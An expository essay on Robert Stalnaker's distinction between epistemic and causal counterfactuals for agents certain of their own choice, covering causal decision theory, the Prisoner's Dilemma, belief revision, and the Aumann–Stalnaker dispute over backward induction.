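# Stalnaker on epistemic and causal counterfactuals for agents who know their own choice

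## Why is it a problem for an agent to know what it will choose?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several people do. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 1996; reprinted in *Readings in Formal Epistemology*, Springer, 2016), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked how a player can weigh an action that the player already believes will not happen. This reasoning is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would be the case if something false were true. Stalnaker complained that game theorists constantly rely on such reasoning but leave much of it to the informal commentary around their models. He wanted to clarify the concepts, both for the players and for the theorist who models them, using tools that philosophers and logicians had developed for other purposes.

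### Comparing actions that will not happen

Someone choosing among ten actions compares all ten but takes only one, so the other nine never happen. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote that "making a decision means choosing among alternatives", in a passage that the economist Giacomo Bonanno quotes in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Aumann concluded that nobody can really discuss rationality without counterfactuals.

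While the agent is undecided, this causes no trouble. Suppose a commuter can take the bus (action a) or the train (action b), and cares about arriving on time. The usual way to score the train is with a conditional probability:

P(on time | b) = P(on time and b) / P(b)

Suppose she gives herself a 10% chance of taking the train, and a 9% chance of taking it and arriving on time. The probability that she arrives on time, given that she takes the train, is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. If she becomes more likely to take the bus, the two figures might fall to 0.01 and 0.009, but the quotient is still 0.9, so she can calculate it even when she is nearly certain she won't take the train.

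A problem arises when the agent is fully certain of her choice. If she is sure that she will take the bus, then P(b), the probability that she takes the train, is 0. P(on time and b) is also 0, because two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The conditional probability of being on time given that she takes the train is therefore 0/0, which is undefined because any number x between 0 and 1 satisfies 0 = x · 0. Even if she knows the timetable by heart, she cannot use that knowledge in the formula. The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by these conditional probabilities, so the train has no expected value and she cannot compare it with the bus.

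Logicians often read "if" differently, treating "if b, then the outcome" as shorthand for "not b, or the outcome", which is true whenever b is false. The commuter is certain that she will not take the train, so she must accept "if I take the train, I will be on time", but also "if I take the train, I will be late" and "if I take the train, it will explode". The quotient gave her no forecast for the train, whereas this reading gives her every forecast at once. If she bases her choice on the statement about the explosion, she takes the bus, which keeps that statement true. The five-and-ten problem, a puzzle about programs that reason about their own code, arises from this difficulty.

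An agent who knows what she will choose needs another kind of "if". Stalnaker distinguishes what would happen if she took the train from what someone would believe on learning that she had taken it.

### Games in table form, and players who know their own strategy

The standard models in game theory are built so that players are certain of their own choices. Within these models, the problem can't be avoided by answering that nobody is ever quite certain of what they will choose.

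A *strategy* is, for the moment, one of the options open to a player. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. A game in *strategic form* is a table that lists the payoffs for every combination of strategies, and it represents players who choose at the same time, or at least in ignorance of one another's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) has this example, with Ann's payoff first in each cell:

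| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: up** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table doesn't show what Ann and Bob actually do or what they believe. To add these, theorists build a *model* of the game, which is a set of possible states of the world. Each state includes a strategy for every player and a list of the states that player considers possible there. A player believes a statement if it is true in every state on the player's list.

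Theorists then also assume that in every state Ann considers possible, she plays the strategy she actually plays. She may be unsure about Bob, but she is certain of her own strategy. According to the encyclopedia, much of the literature focuses on players who have made up their minds but have not yet seen what the others did, because at that stage one can check whether each choice makes sense given the player's expectations. As a result, Ann assigns probability zero to all but one of her own actions, even though she is supposed to be comparing them.

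In practice, theorists still calculate an expected payoff for the option the agent won't choose. Suppose Ann has settled on up and thinks Bob equally likely to go left or right. Her expected payoff from up is ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 3/2. For down, the encyclopedia's definition of rationality gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 1/2, so up is rational. Down has probability zero for Ann, but the calculation doesn't divide by zero because it never conditions on down. It takes the beliefs about Bob that Ann has while playing up and applies them to the payoffs in the down row.

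This is legitimate if Bob would do the same thing whichever row Ann chose, which is plausible when they choose simultaneously. But the theorist is adding that assumption to the model, usually without saying so. Bonanno points out that a model containing only choices and beliefs doesn't specify what would happen if a player chose differently, so it can't determine whether her choice is rational.

Several philosophers and economists would rather avoid the problem by dropping the assumption that an agent knows what it will choose. They hold that one cannot deliberate about a choice while already knowing what one will choose, a view Bonanno traces back at least to George Shackle in 1958. Isaac Levi's slogan for it is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Itzhak Gilboa applies this only to the moment of choosing, since a person can surely be confident today that she will not jump out of the window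 tomorrow. Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, builds models in which the player about to move has a belief about what will follow each of her available actions and considers all of those actions possible. Each state separately specifies what she does, so she can have the same beliefs in two states but be rational in one and irrational in the other.

That does remove the zero probability from the commuter's problem, provided she evaluates the train before she decides to take the bus. It seems less helpful to someone who is reviewing a decision already made. It also doesn't resolve the problem of certainty about other people's choices. If Bob is sure that Ann will play up, he gives down probability zero, even if Ann herself is still undecided.

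The difficulty seems to arise for a lone decision maker as well as for players in a game. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole wrote in their textbook that events of probability zero are irrelevant in decision problems, whereas in a game it matters what would happen if a player played differently. Stalnaker replied in a note that, to the extent this contrast holds, it is an accident of how the two theories are formulated. The commuter's case seems to support him, since she cannot justify taking the bus without some view about the train, even though nobody else makes a move.

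### Belief, knowledge and rationality

In these models, a player is *rational* if, given what they believe, no other available strategy would be better for them. Game theorists usually assume more than rationality, because Ann's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do, which depends on what she thinks Bob expects her to do.

*Common belief* in a statement means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Common belief in rationality is common belief that all the players are rational. *Common knowledge* has the same layered structure, with knowledge in place of belief. Unlike belief, knowledge cannot be false, as Bonanno (2015) explains in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*.

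This matters a good deal when an agent considers something it doesn't expect to happen. A player who merely believes that Ann will play up can be wrong, discover the mistake, and then change other beliefs as well. Stalnaker argued in another note that a model in which nobody could hold a false belief would leave no room for belief revision. Its players would be certain only of necessary truths and the contents of their own minds. He therefore worked with belief, and treated its truth as an assumption a theorist may add for a particular case.

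### Ann and Bob take turns

Many games have an order of play. A game in *extensive form* is a tree: each branching point belongs to the player who moves there, each branch is a possible move, and each end point carries the payoffs. The game has *perfect information* if every player who moves knows all the moves made so far. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, use the following tree, again with Ann's payoff first:

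```
Ann --continue--> Bob --continue--> Ann --continue--> (3,3)
 |                 |                 |
stop              stop              stop
 |                 |                 |
(2,2)             (1,1)             (0,0)
```

Ann can stop at once, which gives each player 2, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives each player 1, or continue. If he continues, Ann can stop, which gives each player 0, or continue, which gives each player 3.

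The standard way to solve such a game is *backward induction*. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, present it as an algorithm. Find a branching point from which every move ends the game, pick the best move for the player who is there, replace the branching point with the payoffs of that move, and repeat until nothing is left to replace. Here it takes three rounds:

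1. At the last point Ann compares 0 for stopping with 3 for continuing. She continues, so reaching this point is worth (3,3).
2. Bob now compares 1 for stopping with 3 for continuing. He continues, so reaching his point is also worth (3,3).
3. At the start Ann compares 2 for stopping with 3 for continuing. She continues.

In the solution, everyone continues and both players get 3. Apt and Simon prove that backward induction has exactly one solution whenever no player, at their turn, is indifferent between two end points that are still reachable, and this tree meets that condition.

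A strategy in a game tree is a complete plan, with a move for every point where the player might have to act. Ann can stop or continue at two such points, so she has four strategies. One of them is "stop at once, and continue at my second move", which is odd to choose because if she stops at once she has no second move. In his handbook chapter, Bonanno discusses a plan of this form and suggests that only the first half describes what the player does. The second half is the counterfactual that if she had continued, contrary to her plan, and Bob had continued too, she would have continued again. He adds that the second half may instead be a conjecture in the other player's mind.

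With strategies understood as complete plans, any tree can be turned into a table. For this one the result is:

| Ann's plan | Bob: stop | Bob: continue |
|---|---|---|
| **stop, then stop** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **stop, then continue** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **continue, then stop** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **continue, then continue** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Ann expects Bob to stop if he gets the chance. Continuing would then bring her 1, so she does better to stop at once and take 2. Suppose also that Bob is certain she will stop at once. He then assigns probability zero to getting a move, and the method that gave Ann a value for down in the simultaneous game doesn't help him choose a plan, because his payoff is 2 whatever he plans in both of the rows he considers possible. Whether it would be rational for him to continue depends on what he would believe about Ann's second move if she surprised him by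 continuing on her first. He should continue if he would still expect her to continue again, but stop if the surprise would persuade him that she is the sort of player who takes 0 when she could have 3.

Backward induction determines Bob's move by assuming that he would still expect Ann to choose well. Aumann and Stalnaker reached opposite results on whether the players' rationality, and their beliefs about it, justify that assumption. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern traces this conflict to their different readings of the phrase "if the player were to reach this point".

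## How do epistemic and causal counterfactuals differ, and which should guide a choice?

Two sentences can start from the same false supposition and still mean different things:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that an assassin killed Kennedy should accept the "didn't" sentence. The "hadn't" sentence is true only if something like a back-up gunman was waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on counterfactuals, traces the contrast to a 1970 paper by the philosopher Ernest Adams. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker also credited Adams with the contrast, but took his own example from Jonathan Bennett. It was probably the pair about *Hamlet*:

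- If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did.
- If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, someone else would have.

The play exists, so somebody wrote it. But if Shakespeare had died as a child, there would almost certainly be no *Hamlet*.

The "didn't" sentence expresses an *epistemic counterfactual*, a statement of what an agent would believe on learning something they now believe is false. A reader who learned that Shakespeare wasn't the author would still believe that the play exists, and would look for another author. The "hadn't" sentence expresses a *causal counterfactual*, which for an action is a statement of what would happen if someone took it, holding fixed whatever the action doesn't influence.

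The difference matters to the commuter who is sure she will take the bus. Suppose she takes the train only when the radio reports a closed road, and on those mornings stranded drivers crowd onto the trains and delay them. If she learned that she had taken the train today, she would conclude that the road was closed and that she was going to be late. But taking the train doesn't close the road. If the road is open and she takes the train anyway, she will be on time. If she used the epistemic counterfactual to choose, she would be discouraged from taking the train by a delay that her choice wouldn't cause.

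### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory builds this point into the calculation of expected value. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in a passage that Bonanno quotes, hold that a person weighing a decision should ask of each act "what would happen if he performed that act". Here are the two ways of scoring an act a, where u(o) is the value of outcome o:

```
evidential:  sum over outcomes o of  P(o, given a) · u(o)
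causal:      sum over outcomes o of  P(o would happen if the agent did a) · u(o)
```

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms reached a similar theory by listing hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts. The agent weighs each hypothesis by its current probability, not by its probability given the act. The commuter's hypotheses are that the road is open and that it is closed, and she shouldn't raise the probability that the road is closed when she evaluates taking the train.

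Stalnaker applied the same standard to games. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he denied that decisions involving several agents need a special concept of rationality. He regarded other people's acts, like natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world. On this view, Ann should treat Bob's choice much as the commuter treats the road.

An agent can be wrong about what her acts would cause. Bonanno imagines a woman who needs hot water and faces two taps whose labels somebody has swapped. The tap marked "cold" would in fact give her hot water, but she isn't irrational to turn the one marked "hot", because her choice should follow her *beliefs* about causal counterfactuals. These are her current beliefs about what an act would lead to, whereas an epistemic counterfactual concerns what she would believe after receiving some news.

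### A model of revised beliefs

Stalnaker's formal model represents what players would believe if they turned out to be wrong. Beckmann's doctoral thesis, *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (2005), reconstructs it in detail. Stalnaker starts from the usual set of possible worlds, or states, with each player's strategy and beliefs at each one. For each player he adds positive weights on the worlds, which yield degrees of belief, and a ranking of the worlds by plausibility. Players have consistent beliefs and are right about what they themselves believe. They can be wrong about other things, because a player at world x need not consider x possible.

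The ranking fixes how a player reacts to surprises. Write B for the worlds that he considers possible now, and B(φ) for the worlds that he would consider possible on learning φ. The model imposes four conditions:

- He believes what he learns, so φ is true throughout B(φ).
- If φ is compatible with his present beliefs, he keeps them and adds φ. B(φ) then contains just the worlds in B where φ is true.
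- If φ is possible at all, B(φ) contains at least one world.
- If he would leave ψ open after learning φ, then learning both has the same result as learning φ and adding ψ.

These conditions belong to the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The earliest formulation that Stalnaker knew of was William Harper's, from 1975. A player who meets the conditions behaves as if he had ranked the worlds by plausibility in advance. When he learns φ, he moves to the most plausible worlds where φ is true. This disposition is his *belief revision policy*.

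Stalnaker's 1996 notes illustrate the structure with three worlds that a player cannot tell apart. He believes he is in world x, whichever of the three is actual.

```
most plausible     x    what he believes now
                   y    what he would believe on learning that x is false
least plausible    z
```

If he learns that he is in y or z, he concludes that he is in y. Stalnaker left the worlds abstract, but they fit the *Hamlet* sentences well. Suppose Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* in x, someone else wrote it in y, and no one wrote it in z. A reader who learned that Shakespeare didn't write the play would conclude that he is in y.

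The causal counterfactual requires a different ordering of the same worlds. In Stalnaker's 1968 theory of conditionals, "if A were true, C would be true" holds at a world if C is true at the most similar world where A is true. (Lewis's version allows ties for most similar.) Among the worlds where Shakespeare doesn't write *Hamlet*, the most similar to x is presumably z, where history continues without the play. So z is more similar to x than y is, even though y is more plausible.

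Stalnaker distinguished B(φ) from the beliefs someone would hold after really learning φ. A reader who learned that Shakespeare wasn't the author would also believe that he *now* believes this. B(φ) includes nothing about that later belief because the model has no later times. It does include the reader's belief that he previously thought Shakespeare wrote the play. The two sets of beliefs agree on everything the model represents.

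Together with the weights, the ranking gives a probability for ψ on learning φ:

```
P(ψ, on learning φ) = P(ψ and B(φ)) / P(B(φ))
```

The denominator is positive even when the player now gives φ probability zero, so Bob can have a forecast for a move he is sure Ann won't make.

The ranking doesn't cover alternatives to a player's own strategy, because he is certain of that strategy and plays it in every world he ranks. To let a player compare his own options, Stalnaker described a way of enlarging any model by adding worlds where the player does something else, knows that he is doing it, and has the same beliefs as before about the others' strategies. In this framework, a player uses epistemic counterfactuals for surprises about other people and causal ones for his own alternatives.

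### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much can turn on this. Two players choose at the same time between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Bonanno uses these payoffs, with Player 1's first:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Player 1 has settled on C and expects C from Player 2, his identical twin, who tends to think as he does. If he learned that he had played D, he would expect his twin to have played D too. Using that epistemic counterfactual, he compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and is content with C. But if he holds his twin's expected choice fixed at C, he compares 2 for cooperating with 3 for defecting and should defect.

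On the causal comparison, Player 1 should defect even if he is unsure what his twin will do. If he gives probability q to his twin playing C, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, which is 1 more whatever q is. For the evidential comparison, suppose he thinks his twin will match him with probability p, whichever option he takes. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p, so he should cooperate if p is above 3/4.

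Stalnaker sided with the causal comparison. He wrote that in a game in strategic form, one player's choices "cannot influence the beliefs or the actions of the other players", an assumption called *causal independence*. Two players who reason evidentially can end up with 2 each, whereas two who reason causally get 1 each. This is an obvious objection to the causal comparison, but each of the cooperators would have received 3 by defecting alone.

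Judging rationality by revised beliefs can also have strange results. Bonanno discusses a definition by Eduardo Zambrano that judges a choice by the beliefs the player would have if she switched. Suppose option A pays her 2 if her opponent goes left and 1 if he goes right, while B pays 4 if he goes left and 0 if he goes right. She plays B and is sure that he goes right, so she expects to get 0, although A would pay her 1. But if she switched to A, she would believe that he goes left, and given that belief B is the better option (4 against 2). Her choice of B is therefore rational by Zambrano's definition.

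### Independent choices can still be evidence

One player's choice can be evidence about another's even if neither choice causally affects the other. Stalnaker made this point when discussing *rationalizable* strategies, which are roughly those a player could choose under common belief in rationality. For games with three or more players, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce's stricter definition of rationalizability forbids a player to treat one opponent's choice as evidence about another's. Stalnaker thought that, in general, only a confusion of causal with evidential reasoning could motivate this restriction.

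Bonanno quotes an example from Aumann. Player 3 knows that Players 1 and 2 may have gone to the same business school, but not what the school teaches. Suppose Player 3 is sure that they did, and thinks the school is equally likely to teach its students to play x or to play y. He gives probability 1/2 to Player 2 playing x, but should raise this to nearly 1 if he learns that Player 1 plays x. Yet if Player 1 had ignored the lesson and played y, Player 2 would still have played x.

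Bonanno asks why Player 1 should not be allowed to reason about himself as Player 3 reasons about Players 1 and 2. Wolfgang Spohn's theory of "dependency equilibria" gives Bonanno some support. Spohn holds that a common cause can link the players' decisions even if neither decision causes the other, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the dependency equilibria. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green also describe a case, modelled on entangled particles in quantum mechanics, in which causally independent choices always match. Bonanno concludes that a belief in correlated choices may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

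Stalnaker could accept the belief and still reject the choice. Player 3 properly uses the correlation as evidence to predict what two other people will do. Player 1 uses it to justify cooperating, which requires a view about what would happen if he defected. If a shared upbringing has already led his twin to cooperate, defecting won't undo the upbringing and will give him a payoff of 3. This reply is persuasive if we are evaluating the single act with its causes already in place. Spohn would not accept that starting point, because he treats the two decision situations as jointly caused.

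Causal reasoning can support cooperation, however, if Player 1 believes that his choice *influences* Player 2's. Bonanno imagines that Player 2 is a computer programmed to copy whatever Player 1 does. If Player 1 knows this, he should cooperate. If he doesn't know it and thinks the computer will defect regardless, he can rationally defect, even though cooperating would have given him a better outcome.

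### Are the two kinds of counterfactual equivalent?

Bonanno argues that, for games in strategic form, a theorist can model the counterfactuals in two essentially equivalent ways. One uses a function that gives the worlds a player would consider possible under a supposition. The other uses a function that gives what would in fact happen under the supposition, together with the player's beliefs about it. With the second, the player works out what would happen if he played D in each world he considers possible, and collects the answers.

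Each approach has a version of causal independence. In the belief-revision version, a player who supposes that he plays D considers the same opposing strategies possible as before. In the causal version, at every world he considers possible, his opponent would act the same if he played D. Bonanno shows that once the player has collected the answers, the causal version implies the belief-revision version, and that a slightly weaker causal version is equivalent to the belief-revision version. He sees no relevant conceptual difference between the approaches, because only the player's beliefs matter to his rationality. He doesn't extend the argument to games with successive moves, where he thinks the causal approach may be too restrictive.

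The equivalence seems to depend on how little the rules of belief revision require in this setting. A player must keep his old beliefs when new information is compatible with them. But he is certain of his own strategy, so the news that he is playing a different one always contradicts his beliefs. His revised beliefs can therefore be almost anything consistent, including a copy of his causal opinions. The same kind of function can record either counterfactual, but a theorist still has to choose which one to record, because the twin's two answers differ. He concludes that his brother plays D if he *learns* that he himself has defected, but C if he considers what defecting would cause. The theorist has no such choice in the business school case, because Player 3 leaves open what Player 1 will do, so the rules require him to treat the news about Player 1 as evidence.

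### When a change of mind shows

Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop the assumption that other players cannot detect a change of strategy. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a gain r, but being sued costs p. Each firm expects the other not to sue, but believes that its own decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue back. Suing therefore has an expected payoff of r − εp, compared with 0 for not suing. With r = 1, p = 20 and ε = 0.1, the expected payoff from suing is −1, so neither firm sues.

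Their models let the other players' strategies change in any way when one player switches. Few strategies are then certain to be irrational, because a strategy is ruled out only if its best result is worse than some alternative's worst result. With Bonanno's payoffs, the best result from cooperating is 2 and the worst from defecting is 1, so cooperation isn't ruled out. The test does rule out strategies in some games. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to k, both receive the smaller number, and whoever names the larger gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 brings at most 1 and naming anything else brings at least 1.5, so 1 is ruled out. Then 2 is ruled out for the same reason, and so on until only k is left.

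Halpern and Pass recover the standard rationalizable strategies if they add the condition that one player's switch to a different strategy leaves everyone else's strategies and beliefs unchanged. They classify Stalnaker's 1996 paper among earlier work that held the other players' strategies fixed.

Stalnaker can reply fairly easily that the firm that keeps the peace is following a causal counterfactual, because a decision to sue causes the leak and the leak causes the retaliation. The firms' choices are therefore not causally independent, so the usual reading of the payoff table fails. Adding the leaks and responses to the game as further moves might restore that reading, but Halpern and Pass found this awkward because each response might leak in turn and the strategies would become infinite objects.

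### Stalnaker's later work

Stalnaker kept both kinds of counterfactual in his later work. In *Knowledge and Conditionals* (2019), he examines how conditional beliefs relate to causal notions such as dependence and independence. Cariani, in a review of the book, describes a "projection strategy" that goes back to Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984). On this strategy, people form a concept such as objective chance by taking features of their beliefs and of their policies for changing them, detaching those features from any particular believer, and using them to distinguish ways the world might be. Cariani finds parts of this too metaphorical to interpret precisely, but he does not report that Stalnaker moved away from his 1996 position. The strategy also seems to need the distinction between epistemic and causal counterfactuals, since it explains how people get from epistemic concepts to objective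 ones.

Gibbard and Harper's formula requires probabilities for counterfactuals, and Cariani is more critical of Stalnaker's treatment of these. Stalnaker proposes that an agent distribute degrees of belief over pairs, each consisting of a world and a function that selects the most similar worlds. Cariani objects that this leaves unclear how these degrees of belief interact with ordinary ones.

In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) held that the rationality of a choice depends on the players' policies for revising their beliefs as well as on their beliefs. This is compatible with letting causal counterfactuals guide the choice. When Ann moves before Bob, he sees what she does. The causal counterfactual about what would happen if she continued the game therefore depends on an epistemic counterfactual about what Bob would then believe about her.

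## Why does common belief in rationality not guarantee backward induction?

In 1995 Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads players to the backward induction solution in games with perfect information. At a round table in 1998, he restated this theorem for substantive rationality, which means being rational at every point where one might have to move, including points that play won't reach. Stalnaker then stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality does *not* imply backward induction. Halpern maintains that both theorems are correct.

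Aumann sets a low standard for rationality at a single point, since a player fails it only if she knows that another strategy would bring her more from that point on. On the Ann and Bob tree, the proof follows the steps of backward induction and justifies each one by a player's knowledge that the other is rational. Bob plans to continue because he knows that Ann would continue at her last move, and Ann continues at the start because she knows that Bob would too. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, identify the exact condition on the players' rationality that Aumann's framework needs when a separate agent makes each move.

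### The backward induction paradox

The proof relies on what players would do at points that they may never reach. The difficulty is easiest to see in a *centipede game*, where backward induction tells everyone to stop. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use this one, with Ann's payoff first:

```
Ann --continue--> Bob --continue--> Ann --continue--> (3,5)
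 |                 |                 |
stop              stop              stop
 |                 |                 |
(2,0)             (1,3)             (4,2)
```

Ann would stop at her last move because she prefers 4 to 3. Bob would therefore stop before that to get 3 rather than 2, so Ann stops at once to get 2 rather than 1.

But if Ann continues at the start, she has done something that common knowledge of rationality rules out, so Bob may wonder whether she will also choose badly at the end. If he gives probability p to her continuing there, continuing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) to him, which exceeds 3 when p is above 1/3. Ann may foresee this. If she gives probability q to Bob continuing, continuing at the start is worth 4q + (1 − q) to her, which exceeds 2 when q is above 1/3. Her apparent mistake would then be rational, a problem known as the *backward induction paradox*.

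In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore traces his doubts about backward induction to a paper he wrote in 1987. He thinks it is now generally accepted that rational players need not follow backward induction once somebody has departed from it.

### What Bob would believe after a surprise

Stalnaker's objection concerns the original tree, where the backward induction solution is for everyone to continue. Suppose Ann plans to stop at once, but to continue at her last move if she gets there. Bob knows her plan. In a passage from the 1998 paper that Beckmann quotes, Stalnaker says that Bob's belief about her last move is a causal belief about how Ann is disposed to act in a situation that both know will not arise. It is "a completely different question", he says, what Bob would believe about her if he learned that he was wrong about her first move.

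Aumann's reasoning requires Bob to keep the second half of his belief about Ann's plan when the first half turns out to be false. Stalnaker questioned this requirement because, if Bob gets to move, Ann did not follow the plan he thought she had.

The 1998 paper makes the point with a one-state model. Ann and Bob know everything that is true in it, including that both are rational. No other state represents Bob's reaction to a surprise, so Stalnaker had to describe it in words. Beckmann thinks this was deliberate, because it exposed how little Aumann's formalism could represent.

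According to Beckmann, the 1996 paper has its own version of the example, with several possible worlds and a stricter standard that Stalnaker called *perfect rationality*. A perfectly rational player chooses a strategy that is best given his beliefs. If several are equally good, he chooses among them using the beliefs he would hold if his present ones proved wrong. This tie-breaking rule matters for Bob because he gets 2 whatever he plans, as long as Ann stops at once. The paper's models are static, so no player changes his mind during play. Stalnaker said in a note that it would be straightforward to add times at which the players act and revise their beliefs.

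### Halpern's five states

Halpern's model, from 2001, shows the disagreement more fully. Pacuit and Roy set it out on the original tree:

| State | Ann's plan | Bob's plan | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | stop, then continue | stop | 2, 2 |
| w2 | continue, then continue | stop | 1, 1 |
| w3 | continue, then stop | stop | 1, 1 |
| w4 | continue, then continue | continue | 3, 3 |
| w5 | continue, then stop | continue | 0, 0 |

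The actual state is w1. Ann always knows which state she is in. So does Bob, except that he cannot tell w2 from w3.

Halpern adds a *selection function*, which picks out the closest state in which play reaches a given point. Starting from w1, the closest state in which Bob gets to move is w2, and the closest in which Ann gets her last move is w4. To decide whether a player is rational at a point, in Stalnaker's sense, we look at what the player does and knows in the closest state where play gets there:

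- **Ann's first move (w1).** She knows that Bob would stop. Continuing would bring her 1, so she stops and gets 2.
- **Bob's move (w2).** He considers both w2 and w3 possible, so Ann might stop at the end and leave him with 0. He doesn't know that continuing would bring him more than 1, so he may stop. If he goes by expected payoff and gives probability p to Ann continuing, he compares 1 with 3p, and stopping is best when p is below 1/3.
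- **Ann's last move (w4).** She continues and gets 3 rather than 0.

Both players are rational at every point. In w1 neither considers any other state possible, so it is common knowledge that both are rational and that Ann would continue at her last move. Yet she stops at once and the players get 2 each, whereas backward induction would give them 3 each.

Under Aumann's definition, whether Bob is rational depends on what he knows in w1. He knows there that Ann would continue at the end, so planning to stop is irrational. The players' rationality is therefore not common knowledge in w1, and the example does not contradict Aumann's theorem.

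### The condition that restores Aumann's result

Halpern requires three things of the selection function:

- **F1.** Play reaches the point in question in the selected state.
- **F2.** If play already reaches that point in the present state, the selected state is the present one.
- **F3.** From that point on, the players' plans are the same in the selected state as in the present one.

The five-state model meets all three. F3 keeps Ann's plan for her last move the same when we go from w1 to w2, but it does not keep Bob's beliefs about that plan the same. A further condition does this:

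- **F4.** Any course of later play that a player considers possible in the selected state is one that the player already considers possible in the present state.

The model violates F4 because in w1 Bob is sure that Ann wouldn't stop at the end, whereas in w2 he thinks she might.

Halpern proved that common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense yields backward induction if F4 also holds. The proof starts at the end of the tree. A player at a last decision point must choose her best move in the selected state, and by F3 she plans the same move in the present state. At an earlier point, the induction hypothesis is that everyone follows backward induction after it in every state that matters for common knowledge. By F4, the player who moves there would still expect this if play reached her. She would therefore know that any move other than the backward induction move would bring her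 less. In the example, F4 would leave Bob certain that Ann will continue, so he would have to continue too.

Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case in which the converse of F4 also holds. In that case, a surprise doesn't change which courses of later play a player considers possible.

### Why Aumann's model leaves no room for revision

Aumann divides the states into cells for each player. The player knows which cell contains the true state but cannot distinguish the states inside it. The true state is always in the cell, so the player is never wrong about anything he is certain of.

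A note in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* explains formally why this leaves no room for revision. Stalnaker's own models use separate relations for which states a player believes possible, how he ranks states by plausibility, and which states he cannot tell apart. If nobody can have a false belief, these three relations become one. Every state in a player's cell is then equally plausible, so he has no less plausible state to fall back on. Bob's cell in w1 contains only w1, where Ann stops at once, so it does not indicate what he would think if she continued. Stalnaker added that players in such a model could not even believe one another rational unless their rationality were a necessary truth.

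Halpern's model also uses Aumann's cells but adds a selection function that makes counterfactual reasoning possible, so the cells alone do not rule it out. Beckmann objects that the selection function allows this reasoning only from the theorist's point of view. The theorist can say what Bob would know in w2, but Bob himself has no policy in w1 for changing his mind.

### Aumann's defence

Aumann compared planning a strategy to programming a separate automaton for each point in the game tree before play begins. Each automaton must choose well in its own right, and "a player may not rely on what happened previously" to excuse a bad choice. Stalnaker could accept this demand, since Bob does choose well given what he would believe if he had to move, but he and Aumann disagree about which beliefs to use in judging Bob's choice.

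Aumann also argued that when a player's turn comes, he knows at least as much as he did at the start. Beckmann replies that this does not hold when play reaches a point the player was certain it would not reach, because the player then learns that something he thought he knew is false.

Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) rejects the paradox as unsound. It gives a proof for the centipede game that avoids the question by assuming rationality only at points that play actually reaches. For the short game above, the proof is roughly this. If play reached Ann's last move, she would stop there and leave Bob with 2. Bob would have known this when he moved, so he would have stopped to get 3. Play therefore cannot get past Bob. But if play reached Bob, Ann would have continued knowing that she would get 1, when she could have had 2 by stopping. So she stops at once.

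This does not help with the original tree. If we require rationality only at the points that play reaches, Bob's plan in w1 doesn't matter, because play never reaches him, and Ann can still stop at once. Aumann acknowledges that common knowledge of this weaker kind of rationality does not in general produce backward induction.

His centipede proof also requires knowledge in the strict sense, and he warns that belief with probability 1 is not enough. Suppose Bob is wrongly certain that Ann will stop at once. She continues because she expects her move to surprise him into continuing too, and it does. Both players can be rational and initially believe that the other is rational. Common knowledge would rule this case out because Bob's original belief was false.

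### What common belief in rationality does deliver

In the 1996 paper, Stalnaker found that common belief in perfect rationality leads to a solution that Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had published in 1990. They had reached it from different assumptions involving small changes to the payoffs. In 1997 Elchanan Ben-Porath derived the same outcomes from common certainty of rationality at the start of play, for games with perfect information and no ties.

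The procedure for finding the solution first deletes every *weakly dominated* strategy, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. It then repeatedly deletes every strategy for which some alternative always does better, until no such strategy remains.

In the original tree, the procedure eliminates Ann's plan "continue, then stop", which brings her at most 1, while stopping at once brings 2. Bob's plan to stop survives because continuing, though now at least as good for him whatever Ann does, is no better if she stops at once. Ann can therefore still stop at once for fear that Bob would stop if she continued. The procedure rules out only the outcome (0,0), so (2,2), (1,1) and (3,3) remain possible. In the centipede game, it rules out only (3,5), where Ann continues to the end.

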